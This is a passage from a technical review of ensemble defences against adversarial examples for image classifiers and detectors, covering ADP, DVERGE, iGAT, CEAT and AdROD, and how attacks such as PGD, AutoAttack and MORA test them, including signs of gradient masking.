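where F is the members' average prediction and H is its entropy, which grows as the prediction spreads over more classes. Suppose one member gives two wrong classes probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.02 and 0.08. The cosine between the two lists is 0.47, so D is 1 − 0.47², or 0.78.

D does not depend on the total probability given to the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the best solution puts all the probability on the right label, leaving none to spread. With the term, the best solution for three members and ten classes has each member split its remaining probability among three wrong classes that no other member uses. At their setting of α = 2, their formula gives the right label only 59% and each of the three wrong classes about 14%, so ADP also makes the members much less confident.

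In each ADP training step, every member classifies the same batch, the program computes D and H for each image, and one ordinary backward pass updates all the weights. ADP needs no input gradients. With five members, it lengthened a CIFAR-10 epoch from 204 to 227 seconds.

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01. Accuracy was 23.4% for a standard ensemble, 43.2% with only the entropy term, and 48.4% with full ADP. About four-fifths of the gain came without the explicit diversity term, although the entropy term also made the members' outputs more diverse. The gain did not hold under stronger attacks. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported 9.3% accuracy for ADP at the same ε with 50 steps and five random starts, and attacks designed for ADP later broke it.

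### Different outputs with the same gradients

ADP's diversity term D can reach its maximum of 1 even when the members' input gradients are identical. Suppose there are three classes, the correct label is class 1, and two members always give it the same probability p(x). The first member puts the remaining probability on class 2, and the second puts it on class 3. Their vectors of wrong-class probabilities are orthogonal, so D is 1. But both members have the loss −log p(x) at every input, so their input gradients are identical, and any step that increases one member's loss increases the other's by the same amount.

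The different outputs still help a little if the ensemble averages them. Each member fails once p drops below 1/2, while the average fails only below 1/3, because the two wrong classes split the remaining probability. If log(p/(1 − p)) starts at 3 and falls linearly with the perturbation's length, the attacker needs a perturbation 23% longer to fool the average than to fool one member. With orthogonal gradients, it would need to be 41% longer. The disagreement protects more against a targeted attack, since neither member ever predicts the other's wrong class.

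Yang and colleagues measured how often adversarial perturbations transferred between trained members at ε = 0.03. Between 60% and 70% of the perturbations that fooled one ADP member also fooled another. With GAL, the rate was above 80% for the worst pair.

### Training members on one another's weaknesses

DVERGE makes use of the brittle but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. To find such patterns in member j, it takes a source image xₛ, say a cat, and an unrelated target image x, say a truck. It then looks for

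zⱼ = the image within ε of xₛ that minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖₂²

where fⱼ is the output of one hidden layer and ε is an ℓ∞ limit. The result still looks like a cat to a person, but member j's hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the truck.

Yang and colleagues first defined diversity as the other members' loss when they classify zⱼ as a truck. This loss has no upper limit, so maximising it could make training diverge. They instead train the other members to label the image correctly, as a cat. Member i minimises

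Σⱼ≠ᵢ Jᵢ(zⱼ, yₛ)

where yₛ is the source image's label.

Training starts from ordinary networks, and the program picks a hidden layer at random for each epoch. In each training step, it pairs a batch of target images with a batch of source images and runs ten PGD steps against every member, producing one perturbed batch per member. Each of the three members then trains on the batches made against the other two.

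This is close to adversarial training, since zⱼ is in effect a targeted adversarial example and the loss trains the member to predict the example's true label. But each member trains on attacks against the others, so it can reduce its loss by relying on different brittle patterns. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the member itself and pushes it to stop relying on such patterns, which lowers clean accuracy more.

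Cai, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble-in-One*, separated the two effects. They made two copies of every layer in a ResNet-20 and treated each path through the network, which uses one copy per layer, as an ensemble member. Under transfer attack at ε = 0.031, a standard network had 0% accuracy. Training on images perturbed against the network itself raised this to 69.8%, adding the random paths raised it to 70.3%, and exchanging perturbed images between paths raised it to 75.4%. Training on perturbed images therefore accounted for most of the robustness, though exchanging them between paths also improved clean accuracy by a percentage point.

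### DVERGE with three, five and eight members

Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of ResNet-20s and tested them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The transfer attack made 30 perturbed versions of each image, and the ensemble had to classify all of them correctly. The white-box attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts.

| Members | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Transfer from DVERGE substitutes, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
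|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

Adding members made DVERGE ensembles more robust to every attack tested, whereas GAL's accuracy under transfer attack fell from 39.8% with three members to 21.7% with eight. But DVERGE's accuracy was roughly half as high when the attacker trained substitute models with DVERGE as when the attacker used standard substitutes. At ε = 0.03, white-box attacks fooled even the eight-member DVERGE ensemble on most images.

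Only 3–6% of successful perturbations transferred between the three DVERGE members. Matching features in deep layers reduced transfer further, while matching them in shallow layers made each member more robust. Matching shallow features worked better overall. Under white-box attack at ε = 0.01, accuracy was 39.3% with features from the first block of layers and 31.0% with features from the third.

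The method also needs more computation as the ensemble grows. For N members, each step takes 10N attack passes and N(N − 1) training passes. That makes 36 passes for three members and 136 for eight, or 3.8 times as many. Cai and colleagues measured 13.5 hours of training for three members and 49.3 for eight, or 3.7 times as long.

### When two adversarially trained networks beat one

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, examined why combining adversarially trained networks should help. Adversarial training flattens the loss, which makes it hard to separate ambiguous pairs, meaning two similar images from different classes. Deng and Mu proved that, on average over these pairs, two fully connected networks combined by the mean or maximum of their outputs make fewer errors than a single network.

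The proof requires bounds on each network's curvature and on a matrix computed from its weights. It also requires that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, the network gives both images of the pair the same label, which is correct for one image and has a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J there, but is wrong for the other and has a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. J is greater than 2 and also determines how close the two images must be.

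The networks must be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. With J = 10, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose one network assigns the right label a probability of 0.7 and the other assigns it 0.45, with the remaining probability on one wrong label. The second network is wrong, but the ensemble is correct because the average probability of the right label is 0.575.

The result depends heavily on this assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it by making a member confidently wrong. The theorem covers only errors on the pairs themselves, not perturbations chosen against the ensemble. It also compares an ensemble of two networks with a single network of the same design, so the ensemble is twice as large.

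Deng and Mu's training method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), fine-tunes an existing ensemble. For each image, the program runs PGD against the whole ensemble, ranks the members by the probability they give the right label, and assigns the perturbed image to one of them. It picks the member ranked r with probability

2^(N−r) / (2^N − 1)

With eight members, the best member receives the image about half the time and the worst 0.4% of the time. Members therefore train mostly on hard images they already handle relatively well, which helps them keep meeting the theorem's assumption.

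A second term applies only to images that the ensemble gets wrong. The term is −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability that any member gives to any class. Deng and Mu intend it to penalise the most confident mistake, but in their formula q can also be the probability of the right label, and the term then makes a correct member less confident. The total loss is the original ensemble's loss, plus α times the members' losses on their assigned images, plus β times this term.

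iGAT was applied to four ensemble methods, ADP, DVERGE, CLDL and SoE. CLDL compares members' predictions and gradients, and SoE uses the most confident member's prediction. Each ensemble averaged the predictions of eight ResNet-20s, and the attacks used ε = 8/255. The table shows accuracy before and after iGAT.

| Starting method | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
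|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 39.6% → 46.3% | 35.5% → 40.4% | 17.4% → 17.9% |
| DVERGE | 41.4% → 42.5% | 39.2% → 39.5% | 17.3% → 18.6% |
| CLDL | 45.3% → 45.5% | 37.0% → 37.1% | 15.5% → 14.4% |
| SoE | 38.5% → 40.6% | 32.7% → 34.5% | 15.9% → 16.2% |

The "up to 17%" improvement that Deng and Mu report is relative, and corresponds to ADP's gain of 6.6 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the gains were small except for ADP and SoE on CIFAR-10, and CLDL lost a point on CIFAR-100.

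The rule for assigning images mattered for ADP. Under PGD, accuracy was 46.3% with the ranking, 42.6% with random assignment, and 41.3% when the weakest member received each image. Removing the second term lowered accuracy to 42.3%.

### Weighting images by the other members' disagreement

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which Li and colleagues published in September 2025, has no diversity penalty. It uses the disagreement-weighted term that they also added to TRS and GAL. When the other two members disagree on an image, a member's own answer can decide the ensemble's. Let x̃ be an image perturbed against the whole ensemble, Fₐ(x) member a's probabilities, and b(x) and c(x) the probabilities that members b and c give the right label. Member a minimises

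Jₐ(x̃, y) + λ e^(λ|b(x) − c(x)|) ‖Fₐ(x) − y‖² + μ e^(μ|b(x̃) − c(x̃)|) ‖Fₐ(x̃) − Fₐ(x)‖²

where y in the second term stands for a list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. If μ is 5 and the other two members give the right label 0.9 and 0.1 on the perturbed image, the exponential weight in the last term is about 55. If they agree, it is 1. In each step, the program perturbs the batch once, all the members classify both versions, and each updates its weights with its own optimiser.

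Li and colleagues compared CEAT with TRS, GAL, DVERGE, ADP and two newer methods, LAFED and FASTEN. The newer methods diversify members' internal features or reuse information from earlier in training. At ε = 0.031, they tested the ensembles against PGD with and without momentum, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. With λ = 1 and μ = 5, CEAT was 85.7% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 59.3% under PGD and 51.8% under AutoAttack. FASTEN, the most robust earlier method, scored 81.2%, 51.4% and 47.7%. On CIFAR-100, CEAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 22.3% for FASTEN.

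Collaboration accounts for little of the improvement in the ablation. Plain adversarial training reached 56.4% accuracy under PGD. Adding the last term without its exponential weight raised this to 59.7%, and including the weight raised it only to 60.5%. The unweighted term only keeps each member's prediction steady when the image changes, so it is closer to a smoothness penalty than to a diversity penalty.

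### Diverse students and diverse weights

*E-SMAD*, from November 2026, tries to get diversity without adversarial training. A teacher network first learns the task. Three students then learn from its softened predictions as well as the true labels, minimising

α · cross-entropy + (1 − α) · divergence from the teacher's predictions

The program softens a prediction by dividing each logit by a temperature. The right class always gets the lowest temperature, and the program assigns the higher ones to the wrong classes in a different random order for each student. In a training step, the program softens the teacher's and one student's logits with the same temperatures, compares them and updates only that student.

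The comparison of E-SMAD with ADP, GPMR and GAL used ε = 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled E-SMAD on 88.7% of the images it had classified correctly, and Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled it on all of them. PGD succeeded every time against the other three defences. It succeeded 87.8% of the time against the average single student, so combining the students did not improve robustness to this attack.

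With the same budget, step size and number of steps as PGD, the basic iterative method succeeded only 40.5% of the time against the same ensemble. The two attacks normally differ only in that PGD starts from a random point. The large gap in their success rates suggests that the gradient at the clean image does little to guide the attack, as Ross and Doshi-Velez found with defensive distillation. E-SMAD's good results against single-step and iterative attacks that start from the clean image are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

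Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, a defence for the cameras of self-driving cars published in August, tried to diversify the members' weights. Their members are object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene. A hypernetwork, meaning a network that outputs another network's weights, turns random numbers into small changes to a trained detector, and produces ten new detectors for each video frame. Its training loss is

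average detection loss + (β/n) Σₗ γₗ²

where n is the number of layers that it changes and γₗ is the average absolute correlation between the members' weights in layer l. In each training step, the hypernetwork generates three detectors, all of them process clean images, and the program updates the hypernetwork.

The attacks placed printed or digital patterns on or near objects. They had no limit ε on the size of the change, because the attacker could change the pixels inside the pattern freely. A patch designed to hide stop signs succeeded 72.8% of the time against the original detector and 61.3% of the time when the members had diverse weights. Increasing β helped at first, but the benefit levelled off while ordinary detection got worse.

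Weights are a poor measure of diversity because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their connections, can make the weights of two networks almost uncorrelated while their outputs and gradients stay identical. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, in a different order for each detector, and trains the detectors on these shuffled images. Shuffling alone reduced the patch's success rate to 49.8%, and shuffling with diverse weights reduced it to 19.5%.

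This matched the 19.0% of a detector adversarially trained on stop-sign patches. Against a patch on cars, AdROD did much better, with an attack success rate of 24.7% compared with 61.4%. In most of the tests, it also did better than five defences that filter, compress or mask the image. Attackers who knew everything except the current random numbers raised their success rate on stop signs to at most 25.7%. AdROD depends on keeping those numbers secret, so this result is only weak evidence about a fixed ensemble whose members the attacker can inspect.

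### Diversity penalties after adversarial training

Pang and colleagues reported that ADP still helped when the members were adversarially trained, raising accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%. But their baseline was weak, because half of each training batch was clean and many of the perturbations were small. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensemble of the same size and design reached 59.2% at the same ε, under a longer attack.

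Yang and colleagues added DVERGE's loss to adversarial training at ε = 8/255. With five members, white-box accuracy was as follows.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 78.6% | 69.6% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial with DVERGE | 83.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 42.2% | 17.2% |

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved clean accuracy and robustness to very small perturbations but lowered robustness to perturbations near the training budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that keeps some brittle patterns for diversity has less room for robust ones. As expected, halving DVERGE's weight in an ensemble of eight lowered clean accuracy and increased robustness to large perturbations. The comparison with adversarial training alone is not exact, because that ensemble trained on perturbations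 against all the members together, while the combined one trained on perturbations against each member separately.

TRS showed a similar pattern, and its gain had almost disappeared by ε = 0.02. In Li and colleagues' tests, plain adversarial training beat every earlier diversity method under PGD. DVERGE's members had separate optimisers too, so a shared optimiser cannot explain why it fell behind. However, DVERGE trained on perturbations that targeted single members.

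Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget can also raise clean accuracy, so a diversity method should outperform it. Cai and colleagues made this comparison for transfer attacks. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training at ε = 0.01 gave 61.6% clean accuracy and 49.7% under attack, while their method gave 65.5% and 51.7%. They did not report the same comparison for white-box attacks, where DVERGE's losses appeared.

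### Ensembles and single models of equal size

An ensemble of eight members has eight times the parameters of one member and takes eight times the computation to run. A single network with the same number of parameters would have about 2.8 (√8) times as many channels in every layer. Such a network is a necessary control because larger networks gain more from adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the number of filters in an image classifier and found that the robustness of adversarially trained versions rose consistently with size. The main comparisons for ADP, DVERGE, iGAT and CEAT are between ensembles with the same number of members, which is fair to the rival methods but doesn't test whether an ensemble is better than a single larger network.

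The direct evidence for ensembles comes from *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which kept the total number of parameters fixed and found that several small networks were more robust than one large network. The advantage came from adversarially training the ensemble as a single model, not from combining separately trained robust networks. However, the experiments used very small ensembles and attacks of only 5 to 20 steps.

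Separately trained robust members add little robustness to an ensemble. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) adversarially trained eight ResNet-20s, each about 62% accurate under attack, and chose one at random for each query, which improved robust accuracy by less than three percentage points over a single network. Yang and colleagues trained the members together, but going from three to eight adversarially trained members still raised white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 only from 48.2% to 48.9%.

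An ensemble can instead use its extra size to recover clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), an ensemble of eight models trained with a budget of 0.22 matched the robust accuracy of a single model trained with a budget of 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 6.4% higher. The single model was the size of one ensemble member, so a larger model might have closed some of that gap.

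Cai and colleagues show that one network can keep much of the benefit of training many members together. After training the paths, they deploy only one, which is the size of an ordinary member. Under transfer attack on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.031, this path was 51.7% accurate, compared with 46.4% for three DVERGE members. Combining three paths from separately trained networks raised accuracy to 54.3% but took three times the computation.

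## Testing ensembles against several white-box attacks

A robust accuracy figure can only be too high, because it counts an image as robust whenever the attack fails, even if a successful perturbation exists within the budget. Training for diversity makes attacks more likely to miss such perturbations, because the members' gradients pull an attack in different directions. For example, Pang and colleagues reported in 2019 that a three-member ADP ensemble was 48.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01. By 2022, a stronger attack had reduced the accuracy of a different trained copy to less than 1% at the same ε.

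### Variations on PGD

Several common attacks differ from PGD in only one part. BIM, for example, starts from the original image instead of a random point near it, so comparing the two shows how much an attack depends on the gradient at that image. *TRS* reports nearly the same accuracy for a TRS ensemble on CIFAR-10 under BIM (50.6%) and PGD (50.5%) at ε = 0.01. On MNIST at ε = 0.15, however, DVERGE was 47.7% accurate under BIM and only 28.8% under PGD with five random starts.

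The momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps a running total of past gradients and moves along its sign:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μgᵗ + ∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the old total remains at each step. If the gradient at some pixel keeps changing sign, PGD moves that pixel back and forth, while MIM tends to keep moving it in the direction that has dominated so far. Momentum did not help against the ensembles in *TRS*. At ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, ADP was 18.7% accurate under MIM and 9.0% under PGD, and DVERGE was 40.7% accurate under MIM and 37.1% under PGD.

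Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops rising. Researchers usually run it with two losses. One is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

−( z_y − largest other logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the right label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 10, 4 and 1, and the first label is right. The DLR loss is −6/9, or −0.67, and multiplying every logit by ten leaves it unchanged. The same multiplication shrinks the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the right logit from about 0.003 to about 10⁻²⁶, which a computer will usually round to zero. DLR therefore gives the attack a direction even when the model is extremely confident.

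More elaborate attacks are not always stronger. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, APGD with cross-entropy lowered TRS's accuracy only about two percentage points more than PGD did. At ε = 0.02, TRS averaged 15.6% accuracy over ten runs under both versions of APGD, slightly higher than its 15.2% under PGD.

### CW and EAD have no fixed budget

Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) weighs the squared length of the perturbation against the right label's margin f, with a constant c setting the balance. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds a second measure of size:

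‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · f(x + δ)

Penalising the ℓ1 norm favours perturbations that alter few pixels. Neither attack limits the perturbation's size to a fixed ε, so with a large enough c either can fool almost any model by changing the image beyond recognition. In *TRS*, raising c from 5 to 10 lowered the TRS ensemble's accuracy under EAD on MNIST from 23.3% to 1.4%, but another table in the paper lists the same two results under c = 1 and c = 5. Neither table gives the size of the perturbations, so the 1.4% could reflect either a weak defence or very visible changes.

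Testing with CW at a fixed c can also rank defences in the wrong order. On MNIST, ADP was more accurate than DVERGE under CW with c = 1 (90.1% against 79.2%) but less accurate under PGD at ε = 0.15 (1.0% against 28.8%).

The scale of the logits may explain part of this reversal. Two linear models with margins of 1 and 10 and gradients of length 1 and 10 are equally robust, because fooling either takes a perturbation of length 1. But with c = 1, CW lowers a linear margin by at most half the squared gradient length. That limit is 0.5 for the first model, which is too little to fool it, and 50 for the second, which is more than enough. ADP's entropy term makes its members less confident, so ADP may benefit in the same way as the first model.

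The usual remedy is to search for the best c separately for each image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* does this with nine rounds of binary search starting from c = 0.001, then shortens any perturbation that exceeds the ℓ2 budget. A report of such an attack should include the lengths of the successful perturbations. If CW fools four images with perturbations of length 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0, its success rate is 100%, but the model's accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is still 50%. These lengths are a poor guide to accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget, because EAD in particular can put most of a short perturbation into a few pixels.

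### Accuracy against the worst attack on each image

Suppose an ensemble classifies all of 100 clean images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 50, and attack B fools it on images 51 to 100. A table of results would show 50% accuracy under each attack, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack:

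(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ 1[ F(xᵢ + δₐ,ᵢ) = yᵢ ]

Here δₐ,ᵢ is the perturbation that attack a finds for image i, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. All the attacks must stay within the same budget, and unperturbed images and random restarts also count as attacks. Restarts can greatly increase the chance of a successful attack. If each attempt on an image has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

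Separate accuracy scores for each attack give only a range for worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the lowest score or fall below 100% minus the sum of the error rates under each attack. For TRS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, accuracy under the five iterative attacks was between 48.6% and 51.5%, so worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 48.6%. It is probably close to 48.6% because the attacks are so similar, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

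AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard procedure for testing a defence against several attacks. It runs four attacks and reports the worst-case accuracy over all of them. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using the DLR loss to target particular wrong labels. The other two are FAB, which searches for the shortest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The settings are fixed, so the designers of a defence cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad step size.

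AutoAttack is not the strongest attack on every ensemble. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) compares it with Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), which learns the sequence of attacks that works best on a given model. Against a majority vote of five ADP members at ε = 0.01, AutoAttack left 10.1% accuracy and CAA left 0.7%. With three members, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, leaving 6.1% accuracy compared with 8.3% for CAA.

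### More steps and the convergence test

An attack that stops too early can make a model look more robust than it is, so the convergence test repeats the attack with more steps until accuracy stops falling. *TRS* applied this test to four ensembles on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

| Ensemble | 50 PGD steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
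| DVERGE | 37.1% | 35.8% | 35.7% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

ADP lost two-thirds of its remaining accuracy, so 50 steps were too few to test it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already found in 2020 that ADP fails against attacks that run until they converge. It was one of thirteen published defences that they broke by adapting the attack to each defence, and for ADP much of the adaptation was running PGD for more than ten steps. Most of the thirteen defences came with attacks that their own designers had adapted, which shows how easily a designer can miss an attack that works.

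If accuracy stops falling as an attack takes more steps, that attack has converged, but a better one may still succeed. GAL's accuracy in the table stayed at 7.8% between 500 and 1,000 steps. Yu and colleagues tested another three-member GAL ensemble, which had a similar accuracy of 8.1% under their version of PGD. Their own attack reduced it to 0.5%. More PGD steps would probably have done little to close that gap.

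Part of it came from overlooking that PGD usually returns only the image from its last step, even though an earlier step may have fooled the ensemble. When Yu and colleagues stopped the attack at its first success, with no other change, GAL's accuracy fell from 8.1% to 3.7%. The same change lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of eight DVERGE members by only 0.3 points.

### Signs of gradient masking

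Researchers can look for signs of gradient masking in attack results without knowing its cause. One sign is a single-step attack that does much better than an iterative attack. Another is a single-step attack that does poorly at a budget several times larger than the iterative attack needs. In *TRS*, ADP was 39.4% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.04 but 9.0% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.01. Such a gap proves that FGSM is useless for testing the model, but not that the defence caused the problem, because an undefended network can show a similar gap when its loss is strongly curved.

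A stronger search that produces a weaker attack is another warning sign. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* attacked a system that randomly chose one of two adversarially trained networks for each image. PGD on the expected loss left 61.1% accuracy. Adding a random start raised this to 62.8%, and choosing the best of ten restarts raised it to 63.0%. The restarts found images with a higher expected loss, so the loss must have been a poor guide to which perturbations fool the networks.

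A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack at the same budget is also suspicious, since the white-box attacker could have used the same perturbations. Accuracy that stays above zero at very large budgets is suspicious too. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guess, so an attack that leaves accuracy above chance at that budget has failed.

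Researchers can also check an ensemble's evaluation by changing how the members combine, which requires no retraining. Yu and colleagues did this with three ADP members at ε = 0.01. PGD left 6.0% accuracy when the ensemble averaged probabilities, 9.3% when it took a vote and 0.9% when it summed logits. Under their strongest attack, the figures were 0.3%, 0.3% and 0.2%. Most of the difference between the rules under PGD was therefore an artefact of the attack.

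This is partly due to the softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities. With two classes, if a member assigns probability p to the correct label, the slope of that probability with respect to the logit margin is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. A very confident member therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the averaged probability, even if a larger perturbation would easily fool it. Yu and colleagues plotted ADP's loss around images that had survived ten PGD steps. Along the direction of the attack, the loss was flatter when the ensemble averaged probabilities or voted than when it summed logits.

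### When the members' gradients cancel

An attacker usually follows the gradient of the ensemble's combined loss. If the members have different gradients, the sum can be small or point in a direction that fools none of them. Whether this really protects the ensemble depends on how it combines its members.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves its main negative result with two linear members whose weights are opposites. In one dimension, let their scores for the right label be 1 + u and 1 − u, where u is the perturbation. Moving u beyond 1 in either direction fools one member. The scores always add up to 2, so an ensemble that sums them never fails, and its zero gradient correctly indicates that no perturbation can fool it. If the system picks a member at random, though, the attacker can succeed half the time. PGD on the expected loss misses this attack because it starts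 at u = 0, where the two gradients cancel, and never moves.

This example needs an unlucky starting point. From u = 0.1, the expected loss rises as u increases, so the attack escapes. Orthogonal members can cause a failure that a better starting point doesn't fix. Suppose two members have the scores 1 − u₁ and 1 − u₂, each with the loss log(1 + e^(−score)), and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2. Moving 1.2 along the first axis fools the first member and gives an average loss of 0.56. Moving 0.85 along both axes fools neither member but gives a higher average loss of 0.62, so a perfect search for the highest average loss returns a perturbation that fails. More restarts can weaken an attack for the same reason.

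When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, one confidently wrong member can outweigh several that are right, so an attacker often doesn't need to fool most of the members. Yu and colleagues found cases in real ensembles of eight where fooling three members was enough if the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two if it summed logits, so an attack that spreads its effort over all eight wastes much of it.

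### MORA

The model-reweighing attack, MORA, gives each member its own weight in the attack and updates the weights at every step. Let kₘ be the margin of member m, its logit for the right label minus its highest other logit, and let k_E be the same margin for the ensemble. The weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes with the member's:

wₘ = ∂k_E / ∂kₘ

For summed logits, every member that is still right has the same weight. For averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to

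s₂(1 + s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the member's probabilities for the right label and its closest rival. The weight drops to zero once the member is wrong, so the attack stops spending effort on it.

Suppose one member gives the two labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Their weights are about 0.02 and 0.48, so the attack concentrates on the second, which is easier to fool. In the experiments, Yu and colleagues first divided the logits by a temperature of 5, which raises the weights to 0.41 and 0.50, leaving out a common scaling factor. The attack still puts more weight on the second member, but the first now also has a substantial effect on it.

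At each step, the program adds up the members' logits using these weights, then rescales both this total and the ensemble's own output so that each has a margin of 1. The rescaling keeps high confidence from shrinking the gradient. The program then blends the two in proportions β and 1 − β and moves the input along the sign of the gradient of the blend's cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to almost nothing, and a momentum term carries over part of the previous step. The basic attack tries five values of β for 100 steps each. A longer version also spends 100 steps targeting each of the nine wrong labels.

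The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles that average probabilities. The last three columns are for the longer version of MORA. PGD used five restarts of 100 steps each.

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.02 | MORA, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 92.9% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.5% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
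| GAL, 3 members | 89.4% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.5% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 92.0% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.7% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 16.9% | 2.3% |
| TRS, 3 members | 70.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TRS, 8 members | 73.0% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Against eight GAL members at ε = 0.01, MORA succeeded on a further 26% of the test images compared with PGD, and a further 10% compared with AutoAttack. It also used at most about 1,400 steps per image, compared with AutoAttack's 4,900. DVERGE with eight members kept the highest accuracy under MORA at all three values of ε. Yu and colleagues suggest that DVERGE did best because its members train on perturbed images, as in adversarial training, whereas the other three methods only add penalties.

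The TRS rows measure an ensemble that Yu and colleagues trained with the official code, because no trained copy of the original was available. Its clean accuracy was almost 17 points below the published 86.7%, and PGD alone reduced its accuracy to 14.0%, compared with 50.5% in the original tests. The fair comparison is therefore between attacks on the same copy. With three members in each ensemble, MORA removed about 46% of the accuracy left after PGD for TRS and about 43% for DVERGE. By this measure, PGD overestimated the robustness of TRS about as much as that of DVERGE, but the published accuracy of TRS still needs a test on the original ensemble.

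Huang and colleagues' ensemble, trained with diversified dropout and gradient dispersion, had resisted attacks using its own gradients better than attacks using a substitute model's, which raised doubt about its robustness. MORA settles that doubt. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, an ensemble of three members trained with both methods had a reported accuracy of 22.8%. Its accuracy was 11.3% under PGD, 9.2% under AutoAttack and only 0.6% under MORA, so the defence had relied almost entirely on misleading the attack.

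### Where MORA's strength comes from

Yu and colleagues added the parts of MORA to PGD one at a time. The reweighing that gives the attack its name lowered accuracy less than some other parts did. For three DVERGE members with averaged probabilities, using the members' logits directly lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 28.5%, while reweighing lowered it only from 27.4% to 25.9%. For eight GAL members, the schedule of shrinking steps caused the largest drop, from 50.5% to 37.2%.

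Reweighing had a larger effect when the ensemble voted. It reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of three DVERGE members from 29.8% to 23.5%, and of one with eight GAL members from 29.3% to 21.6%. A vote changes only when the input crosses a member's decision boundary, so it helps the attack to know which members' boundaries are close.

With summed logits, MORA's advantage over PGD nearly disappeared for some ensembles. An ensemble of three DVERGE members had 38.0% accuracy under PGD and 36.8% under MORA. This fits the linear example, where the summed gradient correctly represents what the attacker must change. An ensemble of eight GAL members was an exception, with 53.7% accuracy under PGD and 30.7% under MORA, again mostly because of the step schedule.

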